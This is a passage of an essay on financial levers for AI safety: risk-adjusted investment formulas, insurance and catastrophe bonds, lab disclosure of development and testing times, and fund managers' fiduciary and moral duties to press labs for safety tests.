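RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) how widely the return might vary, and λ how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a careful lab offers an expected return of 10% with a σ of 15%, and a reckless one offers 13% with a σ of 25%. For a cautious investor with a λ of 0.4, the careful lab is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the reckless one 13 − 10 = 3. λ falls in a boom. At a λ of 0.2, the careful lab is worth 7 and the reckless one 8, so the investor funds the reckless lab.

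Better disclosure would help investors estimate σ, but σ measures only what investors might lose, and limited liability caps that loss. The formula can protect the public only if labs or their investors must pay for harm to others.

Insurance is one way to reward AI labs for reducing risk. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, some owners put on new roofs to get better terms. An insurer could similarly charge a lab less if outside evaluators had tested its monitoring. Anthropic has warned that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread part of that loss among investors.

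An insurer might sell a $1 billion catastrophe bond that pays 12% a year when safe bonds pay 4%. If an AI accident does more than $50 billion of damage, the buyers lose their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Buyers who wanted only to break even would accept those terms if they thought such an accident had about a 7% chance of happening each year. Real buyers would want a reward for taking the risk, so their estimate would be lower. A sudden rise in the rate would still be a public warning that AI labs could not alter. But the payout depends on the $50 billion trigger, so it may not match the real losses.

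Disclosure must be specific to be useful to insurers or shareholders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that investors could price in the risk of AI but more often price in the speed of its development. The paper proposes that each lab name a person responsible for every consequential decision and publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long to check them. If two labs each build a system in three months, but one checks it for five months and the other for two weeks, a shareholder in both can see the difference and raise it with the second lab's board.

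### What fund managers owe their savers

Fund managers have a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the people whose money they invest, so a manager who gives up profit at a lab to protect the rest of a portfolio might worry about breaking the law. Gordon argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that reducing a risk to the whole market fulfills this duty, because it improves what diversified savers earn for the risk they take. The argument is strongest for pension funds, which pay all their members from one pot. Condon thinks it arguable that these funds' duty requires them to act on such risks.

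Company directors, by contrast, owe their duty to their own company and its shareholders. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* concludes that current company law favors other shareholders when their interests conflict with those of universal owners. But American courts rarely second-guess directors who can give a sensible business reason, and a lab's directors can easily give one for safety tests, such as avoiding lawsuits. Neither the directors' duty nor the fund's own does much to stop a fund from asking for these tests.

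Kemp and colleagues think investors have other reasons to act. A university, a church or a state pension fund may exist to serve people far into the future, and it can't do that if civilisation collapses. Kemp and colleagues also hold that investors owe it to their members not to expose them to catastrophe, because members have interests besides money, including staying alive.

They describe six things investors can do: vote their shares, protest publicly, ask governments for new rules, sell, fund safer alternatives, or buy a company to change it. They doubt that shareholder pressure will change a company whose whole business is the dangerous activity. By that test, such pressure has a better chance of working at Microsoft or Amazon than at Anthropic. Asking for laws suits universal owners particularly well, because laws also bind private companies and each fund can worry less that others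 will leave it to do all the work. They rated investors' leverage over advanced AI as medium and found no investor campaign on it. They think investors have the most influence when a company is raising new money, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

### Prudence or duty

The financial argument for restraining labs is prudent advice, not a moral responsibility. By that argument, the fund should support the tests if an accident would cost listed companies $30 trillion, but oppose them if it would cost those companies $10 trillion and everyone else $50 trillion, even though the second accident would do twice as much harm. A duty to the people who would suffer can't disappear because they bear more of the loss and shareholders bear less.

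A pension fund manager has promised to look after her savers' money, so she would wrong them by ignoring a danger to it. But her duty to them doesn't cover a farmer in Kenya with no pension, who faces the same risk from AI and had no say in it.

Managers often say that they would like to press companies on ethical questions but are not allowed to sacrifice their savers' returns. That excuse does not apply when the tests earn the fund $1 billion, and a manager who does not press for them is neglecting both her savers and everyone else.

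If the tests cost the fund $1 billion, the case for them has to rest on moral grounds alone. That sum is 0.1% of the fund, or $100 for a saver with $100,000 in it. The tests spare people outside the stock market an expected $500 billion of harm. The fund owns part of the labs, profits from them and has votes that might bring about the tests, so it bears more responsibility for the danger than a bystander does. A manager who thinks she may not spend her savers' money this way without their permission can ask for it.
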